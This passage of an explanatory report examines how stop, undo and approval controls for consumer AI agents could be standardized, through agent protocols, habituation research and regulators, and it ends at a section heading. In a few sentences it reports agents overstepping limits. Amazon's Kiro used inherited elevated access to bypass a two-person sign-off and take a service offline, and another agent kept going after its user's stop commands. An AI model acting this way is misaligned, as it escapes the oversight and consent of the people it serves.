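Standardizing the labels on controls without standardizing what the controls do could harm users, because someone who sees a familiar "Undo" button has no reason to check what it covers in that product. It is safer to standardize the behavior and let the labels differ, since an unfamiliar word at least prompts users to check.

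A standard would mostly apply to the harness and the product around it rather than to the model. Wang and colleagues concluded from the incidents they studied that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent. The same model doing the same task can fail differently under different settings.

### What agents already share

Developers have agreed most on protocols that users never see. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a harness to tools, Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give work to another, and the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects coding agents to code editors and other programs people use them in. Their specifications use "MUST" for an absolute requirement, "SHOULD" for advice that a developer may set aside for good reason, and "MAY" for an option.

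Some rows in the table below come from Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) and *Tools* (2026), both from the July 28 revision, and from its *Tasks*, an optional extension for long jobs. The other rows come from A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and from Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Lifecycle* and *Tool Calls*, both part of a second version published as a draft on July 20, 2026.

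| Protocol and control | Required | Only suggested or optional | What the user may never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, canceling | For long jobs, acknowledging the request | Stopping the work; showing that someone asked to cancel | Whether the work stopped |
| MCP, approval | Distrusting a tool's description of its own risks unless its provider is trusted | Asking the user; letting her refuse; showing the details | The tool's description of its risks |
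| A2A, canceling | Replying with the task's current state or an error | Supporting cancellation at every stage of a task | The reply, unless the product displays it |
| ACP draft, canceling | Confirming once the agent has aborted its current work | Stopping as soon as possible | Background work that continues |
| ACP draft, approval | Never treating an answer the agent doesn't understand as approval | Asking at all; explaining the action | Requests that her settings answered for her |

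#### A canceled purchase that goes through

Suppose a user presses stop two seconds after her agent asks an airline to sell it a ticket. The harness sends the airline's server an MCP cancellation notice with the request's ID, but the server has already charged her card. MCP lets the server ignore notices about requests that have finished or can't be canceled, and a second later it sends back a booking reference. MCP advises the harness to ignore replies to requests it has canceled, which is sensible for a search but not for a purchase. Over the web, the harness cancels by closing the connection that would have carried the reply, so the reference may never arrive. Every component has followed the rules, yet the user wrongly thinks she stopped the purchase.

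The extension for long jobs helps somewhat, because each job has an ID that the harness can use to check on it later. But the server is "not obligated to actually stop the work", and a job can end as "completed" after the server has acknowledged the request to cancel it. The harness may also stop tracking the job as soon as it sends the request.

A2A's documentation likewise says of canceling that "success is not guaranteed". Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the company's own version, says to expect no more updates about a canceled task if the agent supports canceling, but a lack of updates doesn't show that the work has ended.

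Under the ACP draft, the user's program should mark unfinished tool calls "cancelled" as soon as it sends the cancel request, without waiting for the agent to confirm. It should still accept later updates, so a call marked "cancelled" can turn out to have finished. A stopped agent can also report that it is "idle" while background work continues.

None of the three includes a pause among its cancellation messages or task states, so a company that wants a real pause has to build it into the harness.

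#### Hints and permission choices

An MCP tool can come with four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches outside parties. If the developer leaves them out, the harness should assume the worst, including that the tool may be destructive. Marking a tool as destructive can affect lay users too, because Cowork's Auto mode takes this into account.

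A dishonest or careless maker can give a deletion tool a read-only hint, so under MCP, harnesses should not trust hints from unknown sources. In March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported that no product showed the hints in its approval prompts. It also said that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction, while large companies want more hints than the protocol has.

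None of the four hints indicates whether the user can undo an action. The blog advises developers to mark a tool as not destructive if it only adds something. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably give an email tool that label, even though the sender can't take the message back. A fifth hint for reversibility would let the harness identify which prompts need a stronger warning, though the harness would have to treat it as untrusted, like the other four.

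The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) has come closest to a shared vocabulary for approval. Its first version, described in *Tool Calls*, defines four choices: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. These are hints for choosing icons, and each agent writes its own labels. "Allow always" means allowing the operation and remembering the choice, but ACP doesn't define how broadly or for how long, so the ambiguity that confuses users is in the protocol itself. Products may also offer only some of the choices. In a feature request titled *ACP* on Cursor's forum, a user complained that Cursor's command-line agent left out "reject always", so people had to refuse the same tool repeatedly.

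Undo is missing from A2A's core operations, MCP's cancellation rules and ACP's permission requests. The closest feature is in ACP's first version, which lets an agent report a file edit with both the old and new text. A code editor could use the old text to restore the file, but nothing similar exists for a deleted photograph or a booked flight.

### The case for uniform controls

A person might use one agent for her files, another on her phone and a third that her employer chose. Habits from one could then cause errors with another, as they did for the Beech pilots. Agents already differ in how they handle "Always allow" and in which phrases stop them.

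Emergencies make this worse. A user may need to stop a given agent urgently only once a year, too rarely to remember how. If five agents shared one control, and she also used it for everyday corrections, she would practice it every week. Drivers of runaway cars lacked this practice with the start/stop button. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment, sent her agent three commands that didn't stop it, so a lay user probably wouldn't do better under pressure.

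Lay users also rarely read instructions, and the makers' help pages often don't name the stop button. Users are more likely to ask a relative or a colleague. A daughter on the phone has to know what is on her father's screen to talk him through stopping his agent. A common control would let her help without knowing which product he has.

No company can provide this consistency alone. The first to change also makes its existing users relearn the control, while most of the benefit goes to people arriving from rival products.

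The value of uniform controls depends on how many people regularly use more than one agent. Someone who uses a single product gains little from uniformity until she switches or the company redesigns it. She would still benefit from guaranteed behavior, even if every product looked different.

### The case against

#### Products differ too much

A rule about where controls go or which gestures trigger them would suit some products and be impossible in others. A voice assistant has nowhere to put a button, and an OpenClaw user may see only a chat app. This objection is much weaker against a rule requiring uniform behavior, because "no new tool calls after two seconds" makes sense whether the user clicks, types or speaks.

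Amazon Web Services shows that one company can set detailed approval rules for many products. In its Cloudscape Design System, *User authorized actions* (2025, updated September 2026) gives designers three fixed approval scopes: "Allow this time", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Users choose a scope for routine tools, answer yes or no for single consequential actions, and give an extra confirmation for irreversible ones. If the user doesn't answer, the request expires and the agent reports that nothing ran. The conversation records each decision, including "Approved automatically" when no person decided.

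Most of the pattern's examples involve software commands, so they are weak evidence of what lay users would understand. It also labels the refusal button "Cancel", a word that already has several meanings in agents, which shows that a house standard can spread ambiguity as well as good ideas.

#### Early rules freeze poor designs

Agents are changing quickly. Anthropic has renamed two of Cowork's modes and moved its tasks to the cloud. The July revision of MCP removed the sessions that earlier versions used, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. A rule written at the start of 2026 that relied on sessions would have been out of date within months.

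Changing a bad standard later causes problems too, as pilots found when they met the corrected Baron layout. But waiting also makes designs harder to change, because more people learn incompatible habits every month. The objection is strongest against standardizing icons and positions now, and weaker against a guarantee such as "a stopped task doesn't restart by itself", which would remain useful in almost any future design.

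#### A uniform button can promise more than it delivers

A familiar stop button could lead people to take risks that the software behind it doesn't justify. It couldn't have saved the PocketOS database, and it can't recall a request that an airline has already accepted. A standard approval prompt could mislead people in the same way, because it doesn't help if the agent can act without triggering it. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

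The most serious objection is that a common symbol makes people trust weak products as much as strong ones. A standard can answer this by allowing the common name only on controls that pass a test of what they do, and by requiring products to report when a control didn't fully work. If the industry could agree only on how the button looks, having no standard would be better.

#### Did Ctrl+Z and the square stop icon need a standard?

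The last objection is that companies will copy whatever works. Two familiar controls seem to support it.

Apple's Macintosh used Command-Z for undo in 1984. IBM's Common User Access guidelines of 1987, an early attempt at a written standard for software controls, specified Alt+Backspace instead, and early versions of Windows used it. Windows 3.1 switched its menus to Ctrl+Z in 1992. That fits the case against early standards, since the better-known shortcut spread by imitation despite the written standard. But this took eight years, and the shortcut came from companies that owned whole platforms and could set an example for everyone who wrote programs for them. No agent company has that position across phones, browsers and workplace software.

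The agreement is also less complete than it looks. Redo is Ctrl+Y in some Windows programs and Ctrl+Shift+Z in others. For decades, pressing Ctrl+Z twice in Windows Notepad undid the latest change and then brought it back, while in Word it undid two changes. In a Mac or Linux command-line window, Ctrl+Z suspends the running program. Someone who pressed it there to undo an agent's last edit would pause the agent and leave the edit in place.

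The origin of the square stop symbol is less certain. Makers of tape recorders spread it, but the International Electrotechnical Commission also included it in its catalog of equipment symbols, so its history doesn't clearly show companies settling on a symbol without rules. Web browsers generally use an X to stop a page from loading, but chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use the square, which replaces the send button while the model is writing.

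Both histories suggest that the market can settle on a symbol or shortcut that users can see and rivals can easily copy. They give less reason to expect companies to agree on what the control guarantees. A customer can't tell from a square stop icon whether it also stops helper agents, so a company gains little by making sure that it does. Mistakes also had less serious consequences with the earlier controls. A person who pressed the wrong undo key in 1990 could try another, and a tape recorder couldn't buy airline tickets, as an AI agent can.

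### Habit helps stopping and harms approving

A stop control should work from habit. A user who sees her landlord's letters disappearing should be able to stop the agent without reading anything, and an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a little of her time. Approving an action should take deliberate thought, because the prompt doesn't protect her if she clicks "Allow" out of habit.

Uniform prompts strengthen users' habits, including the habit of approving without reading. A user who gets 30 prompts a day from each of four agents would see 120 similar prompts a day if all four looked the same. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command much less often after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. If that difference reflects habituation, and if habituation carries over between products, she could reach that point by midday. Böhme and Köpsell's experiment with consent dialogs suggests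 that some habituation would carry over.

#### Experiments with changing warnings

In *Improving Security Decisions with Polymorphic and Audited Dialogs*, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) tested whether varying a warning keeps people attentive. They varied the form of the answers that an email program required before it opened an attachment, and made people wait before they could respond. Users took fewer unjustified risks than with ordinary dialogs, and accepted justified ones about as often. Because the dialogs also made people wait, the comparison can't show how much the variation contributed.

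Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) isolated the effect of a warning's appearance more directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. They scanned people's brains while showing them the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and continued to fall. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed, and a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements had a similar result. These experiments measured attention, not whether people understood the warnings or made good decisions.

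*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a later study by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues from the same group, measured behavior. Participants installed phone apps over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app could do. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings changed appearance. This is the best evidence of the four for agents, because participants made repeated permission decisions on their own devices. However, three weeks is short compared with the years someone may use an agent, and people might eventually get used to the variation itself.

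Another approach keeps the same design but makes people engage with the important part. Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, showed people the same dialog many times. One field contained nothing useful until the end, when it held critical information. Some versions prevented people from answering until they had interacted with that field, for example by typing out its text. People who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw a plain dialog.

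#### Do these results argue against uniform prompts?

These experiments are evidence against making every prompt look alike, but not against giving the answers the same meaning, since no participant benefited from being unsure what "Allow" did. A standard could set the wording of the answers and what each one covers, and let companies vary the color, layout and emphasis of the description above them.

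Moving the buttons around would be a mistake. It would interrupt users who approve out of habit, but a user who meant to refuse might press "Allow" because "Deny" was there yesterday. Constant changes in appearance also weaken security, since people who expect a prompt to look different each time will find it harder to recognize a fake one.

For payments and permanent deletions, the 2013 result suggests a uniform rule that doesn't depend on novelty. A standard could require the user to type something that changes with each action, such as the amount or the recipient's surname. Typing "412" before paying $412 directs her attention to the number, whereas typing a fixed word such as "confirm" soon becomes another habit. This would be too tedious for every tool call, so it would work only if the harness rarely required it.

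### An example of a minimal standard

The eight requirements below are an illustration, not a proposal from any organization. They mostly standardize behavior and reports, where the case for uniformity is strongest, and leave appearance largely open. The time limit and the number of trials are arbitrary.

| | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A control named "Stop" is available throughout a task and takes one action to use. The typed word "stop" works too, whatever its capitalization or punctuation. | Try both on every device and screen from which a user can follow the task. |
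| 2 | Within two seconds of a stop, the harness sends no further tool calls for the task, including from helper agents. It may finish a linked pair of actions, such as a transfer, if the developer listed the pair in advance. | Stop a task with five helpers at 100 random moments and check the log. |
| 3 | A stopped task stays stopped until a person restarts it. | Restart the app, reconnect the network and wait past the next scheduled run. |
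| 4 | After a stop, the user sees which actions finished, which didn't happen and which are uncertain. | Delay a test shop's reply until after the stop. The purchase must appear as uncertain, and then as finished. |
| 5 | Before an undo, the user sees what it will restore, what it can only offset and what will stay as it is. | Have the agent edit a file, buy a refundable ticket and send an email, then compare the preview with the result. |
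| 6 | Undo never erases another person's later change without asking. | Add a second person's edit after the agent's, then undo the agent's. |
| 7 | The harness asks before any action it can't reverse, unless the user has allowed that kind of action in advance. The prompt names the consequence, and "Allow" is not preselected. If nobody answers, nothing happens. | Trigger a payment and a permanent deletion, press Enter without reading, then repeat and leave the prompt overnight. |
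| 8 | "Allow once" covers one action. Any wider permission shows its scope and end date in a list from which the user can withdraw it. | Withdraw a permission, then try the action again in a new session and in an old one. |

Several of these requirements would have caught known failures. Requirement 1 would have given Yue a visible button on her phone to stop the agent, although her command "Stop don't do anything" would still not have worked. The version of Cowork that Michael and Roesner tested would not have met requirement 8.

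Requirement 4 would be the hardest to meet with today's protocols. A harness that follows MCP's advice to ignore late replies would fail the test, so it would have to keep listening after a stop or look up the order with the shop. The advice is only a "SHOULD", so developers are free to do either. Requirement 7 depends on knowing which actions are irreversible, and MCP has no hint for that. Without one, the harness would have to treat unfamiliar tools as irreversible and ask for approval more often, which would bring back the habituation the requirement is meant to avoid.

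## Who could set a standard

The eight requirements above would protect lay users only if some organization adopted them and companies had a reason to comply. No single organization can impose them on every agent. Regulators can fine companies only over products sold in their territory. Standards committees can write precise specifications, which companies are free to ignore. Operating system makers and payment networks can impose a rule within months, but only on their own devices or transactions.

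### Formal standards bodies

#### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC, which wrote the stop standards for factory machines, run a joint committee on AI. ISO also has a committee on ergonomics, the study of fitting products to the people who use them. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and a new standard usually takes about three years. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

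Both committees have published relevant but general guidance. ISO 9241-110, which the ergonomics committee revised in 2020, lists seven principles for interactive systems, including user control and tolerance of user errors. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, gives a framework for keeping automated AI systems controllable. A company could follow both and still choose its own name for the stop button and its own rule about helper agents.

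The AI committee's work on logging is more concrete. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging by AI systems, had reached the final draft stage. A harness needs such logs to report which actions finished after the user stopped the agent.

#### The European committees

A voluntary standard can carry more legal weight in Europe. The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of these standards, regulators presume that a company following it meets the part of the law it covers. A company can comply in its own way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

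The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website whose list includes standards published in 2026. The logging part of the same series, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May. In October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes as the first harmonized standard of its kind. That standard covers how a company organizes its work to manage quality, not the controls it gives users.

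CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up. In September 2025 their technical board postponed new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had reached the comment stage, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A proposal for a standard on consumer agents would probably have had to wait. CEN and CENELEC (2025) also described an exceptional measure that skips the final vote if the comment stage ends favorably. The committee then leaves any comments for the next version, so the first may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

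Lay users also have little say in this work unless consumer groups represent them. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, raised concerns about the openness of the process and the mix of experts on the AI committee. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

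#### NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance, though government buyers sometimes require it. In February 2026 it launched a program to support industry-led agent standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* mentions agents that shop and manage email, but not how a person would stop them or undo their actions.

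NIST also asked for comments on a paper about agent identity and authorization. That work is relevant to approval because an outside service needs a way to check what a user has allowed an agent to do. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence purchasing requirements and supervision.

### The AI Act's stop button

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, already requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives companies some room to decide how to meet them.

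A safe state is more like a factory machine's controlled stop than a power cut, but the article doesn't define the term for software. Reversing an output also covers less than undo does. For example, an employer could overturn a system's decision to reject a job applicant, but the article doesn't clearly require the system to deal with the rejection email it has already sent.

Most agents that lay users run at home fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and grading exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as elevators. An agent that tidies an inbox is not on the list, but it could fall under the rules if an employer used it to screen applicants. The article also requires companies to provide these controls to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional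 purposes.

The article doesn't apply yet either. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them that July, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The regulation also moved AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery law, which is to have equivalent requirements by August 2028.

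Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could release a hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without an Article 14 stop button. Agent makers update their products often, so the exemption may not last long, depending on which updates regulators count as significant.

### Protocol groups and platforms

#### The Agentic AI Foundation and the W3C

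The Model Context Protocol (MCP) belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. The protocol can change quickly, and it went through at least five versions between November 2024 and July 2026. Its specification also reaches many products at once, because agents need compatible software to connect to the same tools.

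That incentive doesn't extend to controls for users. A harness that formats its messages wrongly can't use a tool, so its maker soon notices and fixes the problem, but a harness that never asks the user for approval still works with every tool. The foundation could require approval in the specification, but it would also need a test and a penalty, such as refusing to certify products that fail.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the standards that web browsers share. Its Secure Payment Confirmation is a useful model for approval. The browser shows the payee and the amount in a prompt that the shop can't rewrite, and the user confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. A browser could similarly show what an agent is about to buy, in a prompt that the agent can't alter. However, W3C standards are voluntary, and a browser prompt wouldn't appear when an agent buys through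 a direct connection to a shop's computers.

#### Operating system makers

Apple, Google and Microsoft could build a single stop control into their operating systems that covers every agent on a device. These systems can already force an ordinary program to close. For an agent, the control could end the harness and its local helpers, cut their network connection and withdraw their access to files, all without depending on the agent's maker. To help someone in Summer Yue's position, it would also have to work from the user's phone.

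Microsoft began previewing an "agent workspace" in Windows in late 2025, in which an agent works under its own account instead of the user's. The separate account makes a system-wide stop easier to build, because Windows can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

A control on the device can't by itself stop a task running on another company's servers, which is where Cowork now runs. The operating system maker would need to send a stop signal to the agent's app and require the app to pass it on to those servers. Apple has imposed a comparable rule before. In June 2020 it announced that apps would have to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt with Apple's design and button labels. It began enforcing the rule in April 2021, and apps that refused risked removal from the App Store. That threat is weaker on Windows and Mac computers,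 where people can install programs such as OpenClaw from outside an app store.

#### Payment networks

Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and shops that handle their cards, so they could require the same form of consent whichever agent makes a purchase. Both announced programs for agent payments in April 2025. That September, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, with Mastercard and American Express among its supporters. The protocol records the user's consent as a digitally signed "mandate". A user who is present signs for particular goods at a particular price, and one who will be away signs limits in advance, such as "two concert tickets for under $200".

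European payment law sets strict rules for such consent. Since 2019, many online payments have required an authentication code that is tied to the exact amount and payee and stops working if either changes. Exceptions include many small payments.

A payment network's rule would cover purchases well because an agent can't easily charge a user's card without going through the network. It wouldn't cover actions such as deleting a photograph or sending an email to the wrong person.

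### The EU's withdrawal function

Since June 19, 2026, the EU has required businesses that sell to consumers online to include a specific control on their websites and apps, a function for withdrawing from a contract during the 14-day cooling-off period. Withdrawing takes two steps. The first is labeled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, and the second confirms the withdrawal, according to a Mondaq article about the rule in Ireland. In Germany, the function has to be easy to recognize and permanently available, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

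The rule standardizes the words and the effect but leaves the color and exact position to the seller. It also applies to sellers outside the EU if they target EU consumers, according to Mondaq's *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19, 2026*. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* reports that Germany, which had already required a similar button for canceling contracts, proposed the EU version.

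Even so, the change was slow. The EU adopted the directive in November 2023, more than two and a half years before the function became compulsory, and each member state had to write it into national law. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* noted shortly before the deadline that Belgium had not done so. In July, K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) described the rule as in effect through local laws in all member states, which may overlook late states like Belgium.

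The function could also help agents undo purchases. Canceling an order is a compensating action, and it is easier to automate when every shop offers the same two steps. If an agent bought the wrong shoes, its harness could find the withdrawal function and show it to the user. But the duty to provide the function falls on the shop, not on the company that makes the agent. The right to withdraw also has exceptions, including airline tickets and hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent booked a trip to Lisbon for the wrong week.

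The function is meant to make people more aware of their right to withdraw from a contract and to make that right easier to use. It is evidence that lawmakers can prescribe a control, but it is too new to show whether the control leads people to withdraw from more contracts or make fewer mistakes.

### Consumer regulators in Britain and the United States

#### The Competition and Markets Authority

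Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. It has been able to impose such fines since April 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on March 9, 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, even if another company supplied the agent.

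Under the CMA's guidance, businesses should tell customers when they are dealing with AI, train and test their agents, monitor them and fix problems promptly. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out that the guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the CMA is likely to apply consumer law. It mainly covers agents that businesses use to deal with customers, such as one that handles refunds, rather than agents that people run for themselves. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) summarizes a separate CMA research paper on how more autonomous agents could affect consumers.

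Consumer law still applies to a company that sells an agent to the public. The CMA's guidance warns businesses against misleading customers through design or messaging. A "Stop" button that leaves helper agents spending money could breach that principle, although the CMA would have to apply it to a new kind of product.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law written for agents. A company that advertised "stop anytime" for an agent that kept working after a user stopped it could face a deception case. The FTC can also seek an order requiring specific changes to the product. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case about how it enrolled people in Prime and made canceling difficult. The settlement also required a clear button for declining Prime and an easy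 way to cancel.

An order like this binds only one company. To set a control for a whole industry, the FTC has to make a rule, which is slow and easy to challenge. Its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required businesses to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives. A court could also strike down an FTC rule on agents' stop buttons.

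### How two vehicle layouts became law

US regulators have standardized the layout of motorcycle controls and the order of gears in cars, in both cases with little direct evidence about accidents.

#### Motorcycle brakes

A federal standard first issued in April 1972 requires motorcycles to have the front brake lever on the right handlebar and, on most models, the rear brake pedal under the right foot. NHTSA's *Standard No. 123; Motorcycle controls and displays* (2011) also requires every motorcycle to have an engine stop control in a set place. A standard for agents might similarly require a uniform stop button. The original brake layout was easy to agree on because the vast majority of motorcycles sold in the United States already used it.

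Changing the standard took much longer. Scooters with automatic transmissions have no clutch lever, so makers in Europe and Asia usually put the rear brake on the left handlebar. In November 1998 the scooter maker Vectrix asked NHTSA to allow this. The agency agreed to consider it in 2002, proposed a rule in 2003 and issued a final rule in August 2005 that took effect a year later. In the meantime it granted exemptions that let makers sell up to 2,500 scooters of each model over two years.

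NHTSA had little evidence when it made its 2003 proposal (Federal Register, 2003). A 1981 study of 900 motorcycle crashes found that riders used both brakes in only 17 percent of them, but did not determine whether the position of the brakes was to blame. A search of complaints since 1995 turned up only one about brake controls, from a rider who found the foot pedal awkward.

The only direct test came from an engineering firm hired by Aprilia, an Italian scooter maker that wanted an exemption. People sat on two stationary scooters and braked when a traffic light turned red. They reacted about 20 percent faster with the left-hand brake. But they were employees and customers of a motorcycle dealer, so probably not beginners, and they may have known which result Aprilia wanted. The test also didn't measure how they would react in an emergency after years of riding with the other layout, when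 negative transfer would matter.

Several manufacturers asked NHTSA to permit both layouts. An industry association pointed out that makers outside the United States had been free to choose since 1984, and said it knew of no study showing a problem. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Motorcycle Controls and Displays* (2005) that nobody had submitted crash data and that a lack of research didn't prove mixing layouts was safe. It then made the left-hand brake compulsory on scooters without a clutch. Its reply was fair, but NHTSA had no crash data supporting its own rule either, and relied on the general case for consistency.

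NHTSA also had to decide what counted as a scooter. It first considered applying the rule to every motorcycle without a clutch, but Honda objected that a model sold in manual and automatic versions would then have its rear brake control in two different places. NHTSA limited the rule to scooters, which it defined by their footrests and a frame low enough to step through. A rule for agents would similarly have to settle whether it covers products that are both chatbot and agent.

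#### Gear order

Many American cars of the 1950s put reverse at the end of the gear lever's travel, next to low gear. A driver who moved the lever slightly too far, or not far enough, could go the wrong way. In his 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader described five accidents that he blamed on this layout. According to Gear Patrol's *Ever Wonder Why Your Car’s Shifter Goes P-R-N-D?*, General Motors reportedly kept it partly because so many cars on the road already had it.

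By 1966 all the American carmakers had put neutral between reverse and the forward gears, so a lever that stopped short of the intended gear was likely to end up in neutral. A federal standard made this compulsory in 1968, according to NHTSA, although Gear Patrol gives 1971. Carmakers later told NHTSA that the federal rule was based on voluntary standards from the Society of Automotive Engineers. As with motorcycles, the law required what most of the industry was already doing.

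Thirty years later, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Transmission Shift Lever Sequence, Starter Interlock* (1999) still gave no figures for the benefit, only the agency's belief that the standard order had been important in preventing wrong shifts. BMW had asked NHTSA to allow for joysticks, keypads and voice control. NHTSA found that BMW's planned joystick already complied and that the required order applied only to levers, so a car with push buttons could have used any order. The standard's current text, on FindLaw, refers to "shift positions" and no longer only to levers.

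New technology still creates problems for the rule. SAE International's *Automatic Transmissions* (2017) froze the matching voluntary standard because it no longer fully fit what the industry was making. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026) proposes an exception for self-driving vehicles that have no manual controls. A gear lever can also follow the required order and still mislead the driver, as Fiat Chrysler's spring-back lever did.

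AI agents have no dominant control layout that a regulator could write into law. A regulator that wanted to mandate a layout now would have to choose one itself, as NHTSA tried to do with its half-second ignition button. It would be easier for a regulator to require a result and leave the design to companies.

### A mandate, a voluntary standard or a platform rule

The table compares the three routes. The times come from the examples above and are not averages.

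| | Legal mandate | Voluntary standard | Platform rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nearly seven years from request to rule for scooter brakes; more than two and a half from adoption to use for the EU's withdrawal function | About three years at ISO; months for a new version of MCP | Ten months for Apple's tracking prompt |
| Reach | Every product the law covers in one country or region | Companies that choose to follow it | Everything on the platform, often worldwide |
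| Enforcement | Fines, recalls and court orders | Pressure from customers, unless a law or contract requires it | Removal from the app store or payment network |
| Main objection | It can fix a poor design or miss new products | Companies can leave out the costly parts | One company makes rules for its rivals |

A mandate is most useful for guarantees that customers can't check before they buy, such as whether a stop reaches every helper agent, because it makes rival companies bear the same cost. But lawmakers have to define which products it covers, and they can easily leave out the people most likely to need it. The AI Act's stop button, for example, will help trained staff who oversee hiring software but not someone whose agent is emptying her inbox.

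Voluntary standards suit technical details that change often, such as the message a tool sends to confirm that it has stopped. The engineers who build agents can write and revise these standards faster than a legislature. But they work for companies that would bear the cost of complying, so they have reason to turn requirements into recommendations. In MCP, for example, letting users refuse a tool call is only a recommendation.

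A platform rule can combine the speed of a voluntary standard with enforcement. But Apple, Google and Microsoft all make their own AI assistants, and a rule that interrupts rival agents more than theirs would give them an advantage. This is a realistic concern, because France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over how it applied its tracking prompt. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring platforms to apply the same rule to their own agents. The three platforms could also adopt different stop controls, which would leave a person with a Windows computer and an iPhone no better off.

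The routes can also be combined. In 2008, the W3C published version 2.0 of its guidelines for making websites accessible to people with disabilities as a voluntary standard, and US federal agencies have had to follow it since January 2018. Experts could work out the details first, and the law had a definite text to refer to, but the process took more than nine years. With the AI Act, the EU instead set a legal deadline while committees were still writing the standards, then moved the deadline when the standards ran late.

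## Testing the controls with non-experts

Whoever sets a standard needs to test the required controls with lay users to see whether they can use them. Software can check some things, such as whether the log shows tool calls after a stop, but it can't show whether a 70-year-old whose agent has started deleting her mail will find the stop button in time.

### Four things to measure

A user has to find the control, understand what it will do, use it in time and know afterwards what happened. She can succeed at some of these steps and fail at others. The table shows how a tester could record each step when an agent starts deleting the wrong mail.

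| Question | What to record | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does she find the control? | The first thing she presses, types or says | She searches the settings menu |
| Does she understand it? | Her own description of what it does | She expects "Undo" to recall a sent email |
| Does she use it in time? | How many messages the agent deletes before it stops | She presses "Stop" when the folder is already empty |
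| Does she know what happened? | Her account of what is gone, what came back and what is still running, compared with the log | She thinks everything has stopped, but a helper agent is still working |

Asking people what a control does draws their attention to it, so the tester should ask other people or wait until after the emergency.

It also helps to time each step separately. Suppose the first wrong deletion appears on the screen, the user notices it eight seconds later and presses "Stop" four seconds after that, and the agent halts after another two seconds. A familiar layout could shorten only the four seconds between noticing the deletion and pressing "Stop".

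A user who stops the agent at every oddity would score very well on these measures. Hossain and colleagues addressed the same problem in approvals by counting refusals of legitimate requests as well as approvals of unsafe ones. A stopping test similarly needs a harmless surprise, such as the agent archiving a newsletter with an alarming title, to measure how often people stop the agent unnecessarily.

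### Why ratings are a poor substitute

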